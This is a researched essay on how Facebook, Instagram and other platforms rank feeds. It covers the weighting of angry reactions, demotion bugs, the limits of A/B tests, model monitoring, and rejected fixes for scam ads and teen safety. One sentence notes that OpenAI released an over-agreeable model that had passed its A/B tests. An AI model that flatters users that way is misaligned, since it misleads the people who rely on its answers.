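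Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* rightly objects to the impression that Facebook singled out anger for a bonus. Facebook gave all five new reactions, including "love", the same weight. For a long time the problem was that managers did not want to treat emotions differently. Some of their caution was reasonable, since people also get angry about corruption, and one employee noted that posts that provoke anger might be essential to protest movements. The angry face could also express dislike of the post itself. Zuckerberg once told a user who wanted a "dislike" button to use it, but the ranking system treated an angry reaction as a reason to show that person more posts of the same kind.

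After Facebook set the weight on anger to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, less disturbing content and less graphic violence, while their activity on Facebook did not change. The documents don't show the trade-off that managers had worried about. But Facebook changed several other weights in the same overhaul and stopped counting single-character comments, so the change to the anger weight may not explain all of the improvement.

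Unsurprisingly, activity held up. Users clicked the angry face 429 million times a week, compared with 63 billion likes, so even at a weight of 1.5 it added only about 1 percent as many points as likes did. Facebook could probably have learned from a short A/B test in 2018 that the change would barely reduce activity.

### The tool that explained a post's rank

One of the documents on Gizmodo is an employee's post titled "'Understand This Post's Ranking' — How I Miss Thee!" Cameron and colleagues describe it as lamenting the loss of an internal tool that helped staff understand why a post ranked where it did. Sethuraman (2019), in *Why Am I Seeing This?*, had meanwhile announced a somewhat similar feature for the public, which let users tap a post and get some context on why it was in their feed.

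Losing the tool must have made some investigations harder. An employee who found a harmful post at the top of a feed would need to know whether comments, expected reshares or a failed demotion had put it there, and a breakdown of its score would make a figure like a billion easy to spot. But Facebook's engineers may have had other ways to look up a score, so one post about the tool doesn't prove that they could no longer explain the feed.

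Gizmodo's *Facebook ranking ‘too complex’ to be understood* is about a September 2020 note in which an employee called the idea of demotion "too complex", but the employee was discussing whether users could understand it. James Barnes, who left Facebook in 2019, told Hagey and Horwitz that the platform had become so complex that the company itself didn't understand how the 2018 change might backfire. His account is consistent with what happened, though at least one employee had foreseen part of it.

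### Did the new ranking divide people?

Facebook's public reply mostly addressed a larger accusation. "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No," a spokesman told the Journal. In a statement to CBS News for *Whistleblower's SEC complaint*, the company said that polarization had been growing in the United States for decades before Facebook existed, and was falling in some countries where Facebook use had grown. Zuckerberg added that promoting anger for profit would make no sense, because advertisers don't want their ads next to it.

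The point about long-term trends is a good argument against calling Facebook the main cause of polarization. It is a much weaker argument against the claim by Facebook's own data scientists that the new ranking had "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news, because a ranking change can make political posts nastier without being the source of a country's divisions.

Evidence about the wider effects is hard to interpret. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* describes research by Kevin Reuning and his co-authors on local US parties. They thought the change might have doubled the shares of Republican parties' posts relative to Democratic ones in early 2019, but said the cause was difficult to know.

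A more direct test during the 2020 US election was meant to find out whether a chronological feed would make users less polarized than Facebook's usual ranking, according to Tech Policy Press. Andrew Guess and colleagues reported in 2023 that the chronological feed had no detectable effect on polarization after three months. This counts against the idea that the ranking quickly changes users' views. But publishers and parties were still writing for the ranked feed that everyone else used, so the experiment couldn't show what would happen if they no longer had a reason to provoke people.

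### How much control did Facebook have?

Facebook could have gone back to the old formula or to a chronological feed at any time, although an employee wrote that usage and engagement drop immediately wherever the company turns ranking off. It could also remove one part of the formula, as it did when it dropped downstream scoring for civic and health posts.

How well Facebook could observe the feed depended on what it was looking for. By April 2018, three months after the launch, staff knew that MSI was reducing the number of daily users on Android phones in India. Facebook then identified 11 countries where it would balance MSI with more video, and it had made this change by the end of September. It also learned fairly quickly that users thought their feeds had got worse and that publishers were benefiting from outrage. But it didn't know that some of its demotions were useless until a data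 scientist discovered this by chance.

Prediction was the weakest of Facebook's four capacities. The company correctly forecast that publishers would lose traffic, but it launched the change without a reliable forecast of how publishers and political parties would adapt.

Facebook had more control over its feed than the scandal suggests. It could adjust the ranking by country, subject and type of reaction, and two of its adjustments reduced harmful content. But demotion was unreliable for the highest-scoring posts, and limits on civic posts worked only where software could recognize such posts, so Facebook did lose effective control in those respects. The weight of the angry reaction, however, was easy to change, and the long delay in changing it came from managers' decisions, whatever their motives.

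### What Meta publishes now

Meta now describes the feed in more detail than it did in 2018. Its *Facebook Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026, covers posts from the friends, pages and groups that a user follows. The basic steps match those that Lada and colleagues described in 2021. Meta lists some of the system's predictions, such as whether the user will scroll past a post or open a link, along with signals that influence each one. Users can choose to see the newest posts first, or tap "Show more" or "Show less" to temporarily change the scores of similar posts.

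Meta also makes more use of its surveys about whether posts are worthwhile, which it began in 2019. Gupta (2021) announced an expansion of that work in *Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking*. Publishers would find survey answers harder to inflate than comments, but Meta can attach surveys to only a small fraction of posts.

Meta does not publish the weights. Its list of predictions, which it describes as partial, doesn't separately include the chance of a comment, an emoji reaction or a reshare, the three actions central to the 2018 change. Outsiders can learn that the feed predicts whether someone will scroll past a post, but not how much an angry comment now counts compared with a like.

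## Why do faults in ranking systems go unnoticed for months?

Facebook's demotions failed again in October 2021, about two years after a data scientist discovered that they did little to the highest-scoring posts. This time engineers noticed the effect quickly, but they took about five months to find and fix the cause.

### The bug behind the surge

According to The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content over six months* (2022), Facebook was supposed to demote posts from accounts that repeatedly spread misinformation, but views of those accounts rose by as much as 30 percent worldwide. The fault became public through a leaked internal report, which called it a "massive ranking failure".

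The surge faded after a few weeks, then returned several times until engineers repaired the fault on March 11, 2022. Meanwhile, the system also failed to properly demote probable nudity and violence, as well as Russian state media. A fault that comes and goes is hard to trace because engineers can't reproduce it at will, and they may think a repair worked when the fault had only subsided on its own.

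The defect had been in the code since 2019, so it went unnoticed for at least 21 months before it had a visible effect. Like Knight Capital's Power Peg routine, it was harmless until something else changed. Meta's spokesman, Joe Osborne, attributed the problem to "a software bug" without explaining what triggered it.

The internal report estimated that up to half of all feed views were at potential risk. Osborne replied that this "vastly overstated" the problem. In The Jakarta Post's *Internal bug promoted problematic content on Facebook* (2022), he argued that the bug affected very few views because most posts are not eligible for demotion. He added that other demotions, fact-checking labels and removals had kept working.

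Both descriptions could be accurate. Half of all views might have passed through the faulty code, while only a few involved a post that Facebook meant to demote. But Osborne offered no data, as Carpenter (2022) complained in *Another Facebook mishap proves it's too big to manage*. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many extra views the bug caused.

Users had little chance of noticing. Suppose someone reads 100 posts a day, and one of them is normally from an account that spreads misinformation. A 30 percent rise would add about nine such posts a month, among 3,000. Only someone counting these posts across many users could detect that.

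### Two days of violent videos

In February 2025, by contrast, Instagram users could see at once that something was wrong with Reels, the app's short-video feed. On February 25, many users, including one man whose feed was usually "dogs and bikes", reported a stream of videos of people being beaten or killed, according to Duffy's *Meta apologizes, fixes glitch that caused violent video recommendations on Reels*. A 404 Media reporter logged into his account and found that most of the videos were now behind "sensitive content" warnings (*Instagram 'Error' Turned Reels Into Neverending Scroll of Murder, Gore, and Violence*). Minors and people who had chosen the strictest content setting also saw violent videos, according to Newser's *'Error' Floods Instagram Reels With Violent Content* (2025).

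Meta apologized in a statement to Business Insider on Wednesday, according to The Express Tribune's *Meta Apologizes for Surge of Graphic Content on Instagram Reels* (2025). It said it had fixed an error and denied any connection with its recent cutbacks in moderation. But CNBC could still find graphic Reels that night, 9to5Mac's *Flood of violent and graphic content on Instagram* reported. So the fault is known to have lasted one or two days, though it may have begun earlier.

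| | Facebook demotions | Instagram Reels |
|---|---|---|
| Defect entered the system | 2019 | Unknown |
| First reported effect | October 2021 | February 25, 2025 |
| Who is known to have noticed | Facebook engineers | Users |
| Repair | March 11, 2022 | February 26 or 27, 2025 |
| Meta's explanation | A software bug | An error |
| Scale | Disputed | "Some users" |

A later CBS News investigation reported that Matthew Furman, who ran more than 40 pages of graphic content, noticed videos from a few months earlier suddenly going viral on February 26. This is consistent with the failure of a filter that had been holding the videos back, but Meta has not confirmed that explanation. Furman estimated that he gained 200,000 followers that day, and repairing the fault would not have removed them.

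CBS News also found that Instagram's "suggested for you" feature recommended more than 300 accounts whose posts Instagram had already flagged as sensitive. Meta replied that its policy is not to recommend violent content. People notice a change more readily than a bad situation they are used to. A sudden flood of videos got attention within a day or two, while a steadier supply of similar videos was still easy to find months later.

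### What a two-week test leaves out

Platforms mostly judge changes to their feeds with A/B tests. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms. It reports that platforms with over 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year. Across 13 organizations in an earlier survey, most experiments lasted two weeks or less.

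An A/B test reveals only differences between its two groups. If demotions are broken for everyone, both groups see the same extra misinformation and the test shows no difference. A test in 2019 would probably have missed Facebook's defect anyway, because the defect had no noticeable effect then.

Slow effects are another problem. In an invented example, a new ranking fills a video feed with gossip. The people who stay watch 3 percent more, but each month an extra 1 percent of the remaining users abandon the app. Compared with the old ranking:

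total viewing = 1.03 × 0.99^(months since the change)

| Time since the change | Users | Total viewing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | −0.5% | +2.5% |
| 1 month | −1.0% | +2.0% |
| 3 months | −3.0% | −0.1% |
| 12 months | −11.4% | −8.7% |

After two weeks, the new ranking looks like a clear success. In a test group of 1,000 people, it has driven away only five more than usual, which the team could easily put down to chance. A much larger test might detect the departures, but someone would still have to work out that they will eventually outweigh the extra viewing.

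Facebook gave a random group of users a ranking formula with fewer of the terms that rank poor-quality posts, such as clickbait, lower. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that after a month these users were more active than other users by most measures and saw about 0.4 percent more posts, but after two years they were less active.

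Short tests can also make a good change look bad. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy", watch time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks but was higher than the comparison group's after three months. Facebook users who received fewer notifications used the app less at first but more after a year, according to a post by the company's analysts quoted in *Analytics at Meta* (2023).

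Such reversals seem to be unusual. In 200 Netflix tests, the launch decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95 percent of the time. Most of the workshop's participants did not consider reversals a common concern, and thought published examples exaggerate their frequency because reversals make good stories. But the known reversals include changes to how a feed scores the quality of posts, where a company would most want a reliable result.

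The reassuring figures have two other limits. Teams tend to end tests with very bad early results, so the long tests that remain are not a fair sample. The comparisons also mostly concern business results, such as whether people keep using a service, and a test can predict those correctly but still miss a harm that doesn't make anyone leave.

An effect can change in size even when its direction stays the same. Workshop participants said that a ranking change on social media can take about a month to reach half its eventual effect on daily users. If the effect follows a steady curve, a two-week test would capture only about 29 percent of it.

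### When the test groups affect each other

An A/B test works best when one group's treatment doesn't affect the other group, but on a platform the groups often compete for the same attention.

*Estimating Treatment Effects under Algorithmic Interference* (Zhan, Han et al., 2024) shows how badly this can mislead a company. The researchers tested a new algorithm for promoted videos on Weixin Channels, a Chinese short-video platform. In the ordinary test, half the creators got the new algorithm and half kept the old one, and all competed for the same viewers. They also split other creators and viewers into two separate markets, one for each algorithm.

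On one measure, the ordinary test showed a statistically significant gain from the new algorithm, while the separate markets showed a significant loss. In the ordinary test, the new algorithm applied to half the creators, and their videos took 56 percent of the views, an apparent advantage of 27 percent over the others. Much of such an advantage disappears when every creator gets the new algorithm, because they can't all take views from one another. The new algorithm also changed which viewers saw the videos, which further distorted the comparison.

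Groups can affect each other through training data too. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) explains that a platform may train the old algorithm on data the new one generated. The comparison group then no longer shows what would have happened without the change.

As with Facebook's 2018 ranking change, creators may also adapt only after a full launch. At the gaming platform Roblox, Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, describe a new thumbnail format that had no significant effect in tests but a positive one after launch. They suggest that creators redesigned their thumbnails to suit it and that the recommender then showed the improved ones more often. They define the resulting error as:

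bias = effect measured in the test − effect of a full launch

In Zheng and Zhao's examples, the tests underestimated improvements, whereas Facebook's tests probably underestimated harm. They recommend expanding a test in stages, including one where half of users get the change, to see whether the effect grows. This helps, though creators may still wait for a full launch to respond.

### Nobody gets an alert for a missing number

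Facebook's engineers presumably noticed the October surge because the company was counting views of misinformation. If a company doesn't count a harm, its software can't raise an alert when that harm increases. An alert also needs a sensible threshold and someone responsible for responding, as the unread emails at Knight Capital showed.

A company that tracks the wrong metric can miss a fault even when it is trying to help users. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a short-video platform that tried to reduce late-night use by showing some users videos of celebrities telling them to go to bed. The platform ranked these videos higher between 1 and 5 a.m. Late-night use rose by 14.75 percent in the campaign week, compared with users who didn't get the boost, and overall use rose by 2.18 percent. A team that counted only how many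 people watched the reminders might have called the campaign a success.

The rise also continued for weeks after the campaign ended. According to Luo and colleagues, the recommender had learned from people's reactions that they liked celebrity videos, so it kept showing them similar ones. The platform could switch off the boost immediately, but this did not undo what the recommender had learned from it.

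Nor is the problem confined to feeds, since OpenAI released an over-agreeable model that had passed its A/B tests.

### What holdouts add

A holdout keeps a group of users off a change for months or years so the company can measure lasting effects. Facebook's two-year result came from a holdout. Twitter kept some users on a chronological feed from 2016, and a 2022 paper cited by Cunningham and colleagues found that those users saw about 38 percent fewer posts a day than others.

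Holdouts can also measure many changes together. In *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), Netflix left a small share of members on an old version of its recommender while giving everyone else a series of improvements it had already tested separately. Measuring changes together can reveal harms too small to detect one at a time. If 20 changes each drive away 0.05 percent of users, each might pass its own test, but together they would drive away about 1 percent.

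A company could also use a holdout to detect faults. Suppose false posts account for 20 of every 10,000 views in the holdout, where posts aren't demoted, and 10 of every 10,000 among everyone else. If the gap suddenly closes, demotions have probably stopped working, even if total misinformation has risen for other reasons.

### What holdouts cost

During a holdout, engineers have to keep the old version running, and the people in the holdout group miss any improvements, including safety measures. Facebook could measure the effect of its quality terms only by showing some people more clickbait. Meta's *Integrity holdouts* describes another kind of holdout, in which the company leaves a small sample of rule-breaking posts up for as long as seven days to measure how well its enforcement works. The company never delays action on severe violations such as images of child exploitation.

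Without further tests, a holdout that covers many changes also can't show which one caused a problem. Like the 2020 chronological-feed experiment, it doesn't measure the effects of creators adapting to the new ranking.

Dividing creators as well as viewers into separate test groups deals with this problem, but it changes the product, because each viewer can see videos from fewer creators. *The Price of Isolation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect at Snap, the company behind Snapchat. Every group had the same ranking, but some could see videos from fewer creators. When the available share of creators fell from 70 to 10 percent, people spent 12.3 percent less time watching videos from new and unfamiliar sources. The effect on the whole feed was about a tenth as large, but tests of how to promote new creators depend on people watching new and unfamiliar sources.

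The loss arises because the best match in a small collection is usually worse than the best in a large one. If videos' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the best of 99 videos scores 99 on average and the best of nine scores 90. With ten times as many videos in both collections, the gap almost vanishes. But if a few videos suit a viewer far better than all the others, Shen and colleagues show that it does not vanish however large the platform becomes:

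share of quality lost ≈ 1 − p^(1/α)

Here p is the share of creators who remain, and a lower α means the best matches stand out more. A company can estimate this loss and allow for it, but it can't run a perfectly separate test that also reproduces the full platform.

### Keeping track of a thousand models

Companies can find some faults by checking their models continuously, without running experiments. Meta's *Journey to 1000 models* (2025) describes how Instagram engineers built such a system. This is the company's own account, and it gives no count of the faults the system caught or missed.

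At the start of 2023, Instagram had on the order of ten models running on graphics chips, according to the abstract of a talk at @Scale, an engineering conference. By 2025 it had more than 1,000 models in use, though the two counts may not cover the same kinds of model. Different models choose and rank posts, comments, notifications and suggestions of whom to tag, and each team's experiments add more models.

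Before the new system, Instagram's teams kept separate lists of their live models, if they kept any. An engineer who received an alert at night might have to ask the model's owner what the model did and how much it mattered. If the model was part of a small experiment, the engineer could end the experiment and send users back to the main model, but a fault in the main model had no such easy fix. Instagram also lacked a shared measure of prediction quality, and its engineers acknowledge that "quality issues went unnoticed".

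Instagram's engineers first built an inventory that records each model's purpose and importance. The name "ig_stories_tray_mtml", for example, lists the app, the feature, the place where it appears and the type of model, in that order. Monitoring software uses the inventory to set up alerts automatically, so teams no longer have to remember to. To qualify for closer monitoring, a team must have someone on call at all hours and prove that its model contributes to important business measures. This rule favors the models that matter most commercially, which may not be the ones that could do the most harm.

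The engineers also automated launches. Their software replays recorded traffic to find how much work a new model can handle, estimates the computing resources it will need, and moves users over in stages. Preparing a launch now takes hours instead of days, and Instagram went from a few launches a week to more than ten. Meta says the automation greatly reduced launch-related incidents. But these checks mainly test whether the servers can handle the load, and the faster pace gives staff more changes to monitor.

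The third part of the system checks whether models still predict users' actions well. Ordinary monitoring would miss a decline, because a model that shows cooking videos to a golf fan still answers every request on time. Instagram uses two measures:

calibration = predicted rate of an action ÷ actual rate

normalized entropy = model's average error ÷ error from always predicting the average rate

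If a model predicts that 2 percent of people will click and only 1 percent do, its calibration is 2, when it should be close to 1. But a model that predicted the same average chance of a click for every post could have perfect calibration and be useless for ranking. Its normalized entropy would be 1, and a useful model should score lower. Instagram calls a model stable only if both measures stay within their normal range for every action it predicts. Instagram's engineers report that teams have since found hidden faults and fixed them faster.

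These measures would catch a model that had become bad at predicting what people do, but they don't measure whether Instagram should recommend a video. Furman said his violent videos got more engagement than anything else he posted. A model that correctly predicted this would count as stable, and if a separate filter failed, its accurate predictions could help push the videos to the top of the feed.

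## Is it that companies cannot steer these systems, or that they choose not to?

Bugs and misleading tests explain some of the harm that feeds and ad systems do. A simpler explanation for much of the rest is that the company knew about the problem, had a way to reduce it, and decided the remedy was not worth it. If so, it is too lenient to say the company lost control of its algorithm, because it let the harm continue for business reasons.

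Three questions help to tell a decision from an accident:

- Did someone with the power to act know about the harm?
- Did the company have a fix that worked, or good evidence that one would?
- Who turned the fix down, and why?

The answers usually show whether the company did not know about the harm, could not stop it or chose not to. The reason for a refusal also matters, because rejecting a fix because it would also bury legitimate news is a different choice from rejecting it to protect revenue.

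| Case | Did they know? | Did they have a fix? | Who declined it, and why? | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital's router, 2012 | Yes, within minutes | Only a full shutdown, which nobody had the job of ordering | Nobody | Inability |
| Facebook's useless demotions, before 2019 | No | They hadn't looked for one | Nobody | Ignorance |
| Facebook's weight on angry reactions, 2019–2020 | Yes | Yes, a lower weight | Managers, who wanted to treat all reactions alike | Unwillingness |

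Zuckerberg's condition for the reshare fix, that it must not cost much MSI, puts that case with the angry reactions.

### When steering worked

If recommendation systems were beyond steering, companies would fail even when they tried hard. Several have tried and largely got what they wanted.

In January 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules, and less harmful misinformation, such as phony cures for serious illnesses. The videos stayed on the site, and YouTube expected the change to apply to less than 1 percent of its content. According to YouTube (2019), it made more than 30 changes that year, and by early autumn Americans were spending 70 percent less time watching these videos through recommendations from channels they didn't subscribe to.

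The Washington Post pointed out that YouTube didn't publish the viewing times behind the percentage. YouTube could also count only the borderline videos it recognized. If its software missed half of all borderline videos, and people watched the missed ones as much as before, the true fall was 35 percent. Even a fall of that size would be hard to explain if YouTube couldn't steer its system. The number of changes suggests that YouTube achieved the fall by repeatedly adjusting the system and measuring the results, which doesn't require predicting the effect of each change accurately.

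Facebook moved faster in an emergency. At the start of November 2020, it made 63 "break glass" changes to push down untrustworthy sources of election news, Courthouse News reported. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the changes cut views of misinformation by at least 24 percent. The paper compared the feed at different times, so changes in the news after the election could account for some of the fall.

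The emergency changes also overlapped with the chronological-feed experiment that found no detectable effect on polarization. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) found that Facebook's ranking showed people less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed did. Bagchi and colleagues objected that readers might take this as a finding about Facebook's normal ranking, when the emergency version was in use for part of the study. *Science* published their letter with a response from Guess and colleagues (Beckwith, 2024, *Science publishes eLetter on 2023 study by Guess et al*). Guess and colleagues had already cautioned in the original paper that results might differ outside a polarized election campaign. Because people were randomly assigned to the feeds, the study still fairly compares the two as they were that autumn,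 but not as they were in an ordinary month.

Facebook's changes reduced the misinformation people saw, but the company kept them only temporarily, though measures that are tolerable for a few weeks might hold back too much legitimate news if they became permanent.

Meta has since steered political content in both directions. It began showing less of it in 2021, and in early 2024 it stopped recommending political posts from accounts people didn't follow on Instagram and Threads. In January 2025 it reversed course. Xinhua's *Meta to phase back in political content on Facebook, Instagram, Threads* (2025) reported that the amount each person saw would depend on personal signals. By that September, Meta had promised in *Our Approach to Political Content* to treat politics more like any other subject.

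Meta's decision to resume recommending political content on Threads and Instagram is at least as likely to reflect a change in what the company wanted as an inability to identify that content. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, wrote that it had "proven impractical to draw a red line" around political content, according to Engadget's *Threads and Instagram will recommend political content after all*. The line is blurry, since a post about a school closure may or may not be political, but it was just as blurry when Meta introduced the restriction. Users can also still choose to see less political content, a setting that requires Meta to keep deciding which posts are political. The reversal came as part of a wider overhaul of moderation, two weeks before Donald Trump returned to the presidency.

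The fastest case of steering benefited one user. Platformer's *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system* reports that Twitter's engineers multiplied the scores of all Musk's posts by 1,000 in February 2023, the day after a post he wrote during the Super Bowl disappointed him. On a scale like the one in the earlier example, a dull post's score would rise from 0.01 to 10, above the political jibe's 0.745. *Elon Musk says Twitter will sue a ‘disgruntled employee’* (Mollman, 2023) reports that Musk called the article "bogus". He acknowledged only a brief bug.

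Gravino, Lo Sardo and Brugnoli (2024) treated the change as deliberate. They found that it raised the visibility of Musk's posts and the total engagement with them, but did not make each viewer more likely to engage. Users soon complained that he was filling their feeds. Twitter then lowered the multiplier but did not remove it, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk reportedly had his own tweets prioritized out of jealousy*. The engineers had moved the feed in the intended direction within a day but badly misjudged how far to move it.

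### Scam ads with a spending limit

Meta's internal records on scam advertising show unusually clearly what the company was willing to give up. Reuters' *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads* (2025) drew on documents that Meta's finance, policy, engineering and safety staff had written since 2021. In late 2024 Meta projected that about 10 percent of its revenue that year, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Staff compiled weekly reports on the "Scammiest Scammers" and estimated that Meta's platforms showed people 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, those with clear signs of fraud.

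According to PPC Land, Meta banned an advertiser only if its software estimated at least a 95 percent chance of fraud. Below that level, Meta charged suspected scammers a surcharge on their ads, known as a "penalty bid".

Any such threshold implies a judgment about two kinds of mistake. Banning an advertiser makes sense when:

chance of fraud × harm from leaving a scammer > chance of honesty × harm from banning an honest advertiser

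A 95 percent threshold balances the two harms only if banning an honest advertiser is 19 times as bad as leaving a scammer, because 0.95 is 19 times 0.05. At 80 percent, the ratio would be four to one. A wrongful ban can ruin a small shop that finds its customers on Facebook, but 19 to 1 is a high ratio when scammers may be taking people's savings. The penalty bid should reduce the harm from scammers somewhat, since higher prices should drive some of them away, but Meta also collects the higher price from those who stay.

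For the first half of 2025, Meta's managers also told staff not to give up more than 0.15 percent of total revenue, or about $135 million, by acting against suspect advertisers. Scams and banned goods brought in an estimated 10.1 percent, so under this limit staff could remove about one dollar in every 67 of that revenue. Executives did plan to reduce the share gradually, to 7.3 percent in 2025 and 5.8 percent by 2027.

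Meta called the 10 percent estimate "overly inclusive", according to BestMediaInfo's *Meta made billions from scam ads, reports say; company disputes figures*. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that the 0.15 percent figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. According to *Bombshell report exposes how Meta relied on scam ad profits*, he also said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58 percent in 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million scam ads so far in 2025. The fall in reports is encouraging, though people may stop reporting ads if nothing happens when they do. The number of removals is harder to interpret because some ads reach far more people than others.

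Meta cannot stop all fraud, because scammers open new accounts under new names and no software identifies fraud with certainty. But its managers wrote of stopping at a sum of money, whereas a company doing all it could would stop only when it could no longer detect fraud.

### Fixes that Instagram turned down

In August 2026 four US states took Meta to trial in Oakland, California, accusing it of deliberately designing features that addict children. The trial produced sworn evidence about why Instagram had rejected one fix.

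In 2021 Instagram introduced "Take a Break", a reminder to pause after a long session. Users had to turn it on themselves. George Volichenko, a data scientist who joined Instagram's well-being team in 2022, testified that only about two in every 1,000 teenagers who used the app each week adopted its tools against excessive use, a figure he called almost negligible (Stanciuc, 2026, *Two teens in a thousand used it. Meta kept it opt-in*). His team proposed turning the reminder on automatically for younger teens, because people tend to keep default settings. The team didn't get approval because "the tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable", he testified (ABC7 Los Angeles, 2026, *Instagram chief takes the stand in a trial pitting Meta against states*). Those metrics measured how often and how long people used Meta's products.

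Instagram made the reminder the default for teenagers in late 2024, after the states sued. According to NPR's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026), Mosseri said the reminders had "helped, but not nearly as much as we hoped" and that he wished Instagram had fixed the low uptake sooner. He also argued that no single feature could solve the problem and that Instagram had launched many.

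The states' lawyer raised a blog post in which Mosseri had written that more than 90 percent of people who used the reminder kept it on. According to an internal document, 1.8 percent of teens used it at one point, which is higher than Volichenko's figure but still tiny. At that rate, about 18 of every 1,000 teens would have used the reminder, and about 17 would have kept it on. Mosseri's statistic could be accurate and still give parents a very misleading idea of how many teens the reminder reached.

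Staff clearly knew about the low uptake, and changing a default is easy. The fix may not have done much good, though, because a teenager can dismiss a reminder. Volichenko also doesn't say who made the decision, and he left the company because he felt its values didn't match his own.

Private accounts are a more serious example, since they make it harder for adult strangers to contact children. After Babel's *Meta’s Child Sex-Trafficking Problem*, citing a brief by people suing Meta, reports that the company's researchers recommended in 2019 making teenagers' accounts private by default, but its leaders first asked how this would affect growth and engagement. The Office of Senator Brian Schatz quotes a filing in which plaintiffs allege that Meta dropped the idea because it would "likely smash engagement". Tech Oversight (2025), a group that campaigns against large technology companies, reports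 that Instagram's growth team estimated the change would lose 1.5 million monthly teenage users a year.

These are the plaintiffs' selections from a large set of documents. Meta's *Beyond the Headlines* (2026) points out that in 2021, three years before it introduced private accounts for teenagers generally, the company announced private accounts by default for new users under 16 in the United States and under 18 in some other countries. For many of the youngest users, the delay was therefore about two years instead of five, though the risk was already known and the fix needed no new technology.

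Instagram also began testing hidden like counts in 2019. Harvard's Shorenstein Center found in Meta's internal documents that hiding the counts reduced engagement and revenue but made likes matter less to teenagers and improved their well-being. Meta later made hiding likes optional.

The Oakland jury never ruled on the evidence because Meta settled with the states on August 26, nine days into the trial, without admitting wrongdoing. Meta agreed to pay about $17 billion and change its apps, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*. Juries in New Mexico and Los Angeles had already found against Meta in other cases that March, as Fox Business' *Jury finds Meta, Google liable in landmark social media addiction trial* reported.

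Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) lists the changes for teenagers, including a two-hour daily limit that only a parent can lift, like counts hidden by default, prompts after every 15 minutes of continuous use, and the option of a feed without personalized recommendations. As with the Variance Reduction System for housing ads, legal pressure produced changes that Meta could have made earlier. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Meta also has a year to learn to tell children under 13, teenagers and adults apart with a required level of accuracy. This requirement may test what the company is able to do.

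Meta can reasonably defend some of its earlier refusals by arguing that teenagers who reach a limit on one app move to another. If only Instagram closes at midnight, some of them will open TikTok instead of going to sleep, and Instagram will lose viewers. Roughly $5 billion of the payment therefore depends on rivals accepting similar terms. The defence works for time limits but not for scam ads, because few users would leave Instagram to follow scammers who moved their ads to another app.

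### What a company would rather not know

Calling a refusal a choice assumes that the people who refused knew what they were choosing. But a company's motives affect what it tries to find out. Suppose managers will never launch a fix that lowers engagement. A study of the harm is then worth very little to them:

value of a study to the company = (chance it changes a decision × gain from the better decision) − cost − legal risk

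Such studies have almost no chance of changing a decision, so they bring the company only cost and legal risk. The company then stops paying for them, and it stays ignorant without anyone having to conceal anything.

Knowledge can also fail to reach the people who could act on it. NPR reported that when Instagram staff were preparing a presentation for Mosseri on harmful content that teenagers saw, Meta's lawyers advised them to limit the data in it because of his "litigation exposure". Mosseri said he hadn't known about this, and that it made sense to check that the information was accurate. Volichenko said someone had told him that his well-being team existed mainly to protect Meta in lawsuits. If that is right, "Meta knew" is too vague, because a data scientist may know about a harm for years before the executive who could end it finds out, if the executive ever does.

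A company can benefit legally from not knowing how old its users are. US privacy law restricts the collection of data from children under 13 without a parent's consent, and a service for the general public has the clearest duties once it knows that a user is that young. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, testified that Instagram's attitude to such users was "don't ask, don't tell" (Ortutay, 2026, *Former Meta engineer says Instagram took a 'don't ask, don't tell' approach*). Meta rejected the claims made by the states in the case.

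In a similar dispute over Meta's virtual reality products, a former researcher accused the company of erasing data on the grooming of children. Meta's spokeswoman replied that privacy rules govern data collected from children without parental consent. Sattizahn (2025), in *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn*, called the company's responses dishonest. Privacy law does require some deletion, so it is hard for outsiders to tell whether a company deleted data to comply with the law or because doing so suited it.

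Inability can also begin as a choice. According to Claims Journal's *Instagram Suggested ‘Groomers’ Connect With Minors, FTC Says* (2025), an Instagram presentation shown at a 2025 trial stated that, because of limited resources, "we will not be doing major proactive work" on scams, harassment and some forms of child exploitation. The Meta executive Guy Rosen denied that the company had starved the team of resources and said that nobody in the industry had invested as much. Still, a team can honestly say that it can't find the scams when someone else has decided not to give it enough staff.

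This argument has limits, because Meta measured a great deal. Its staff estimated the revenue from scams, counted the teenagers who used the break reminder and tested hidden likes. But they often lacked a good estimate of how much a fix would hurt the business. Volichenko described "a lot of fear" that a default reminder would sharply lower engagement, and said that several levels of management would then have had to explain the fall to their superiors. Similar fears about the angry reaction looked exaggerated once Facebook set its weight to zero and activity held up. Managers who refuse a fix because of a loss that nobody has measured are unwilling to make the change, but they also don't know how large the loss would be.

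### Fewer hand-set levers?

All the fixes so far relied on something people could adjust, such as a weight, a default or a multiplier. Newer ranking systems leave more to a model that learns from data. X's older system had hundreds of hand-engineered features, according to the newsletter helloai. These are inputs that engineers choose and define, such as how often a user has liked an author's posts.

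In January 2026, X published the code of a replacement algorithm. xAI's *x algorithm* states that X has removed every hand-engineered feature and most heuristics, or rules of thumb. Instead, a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, uses the user's history of likes, replies and shares to predict how they will react to each post.

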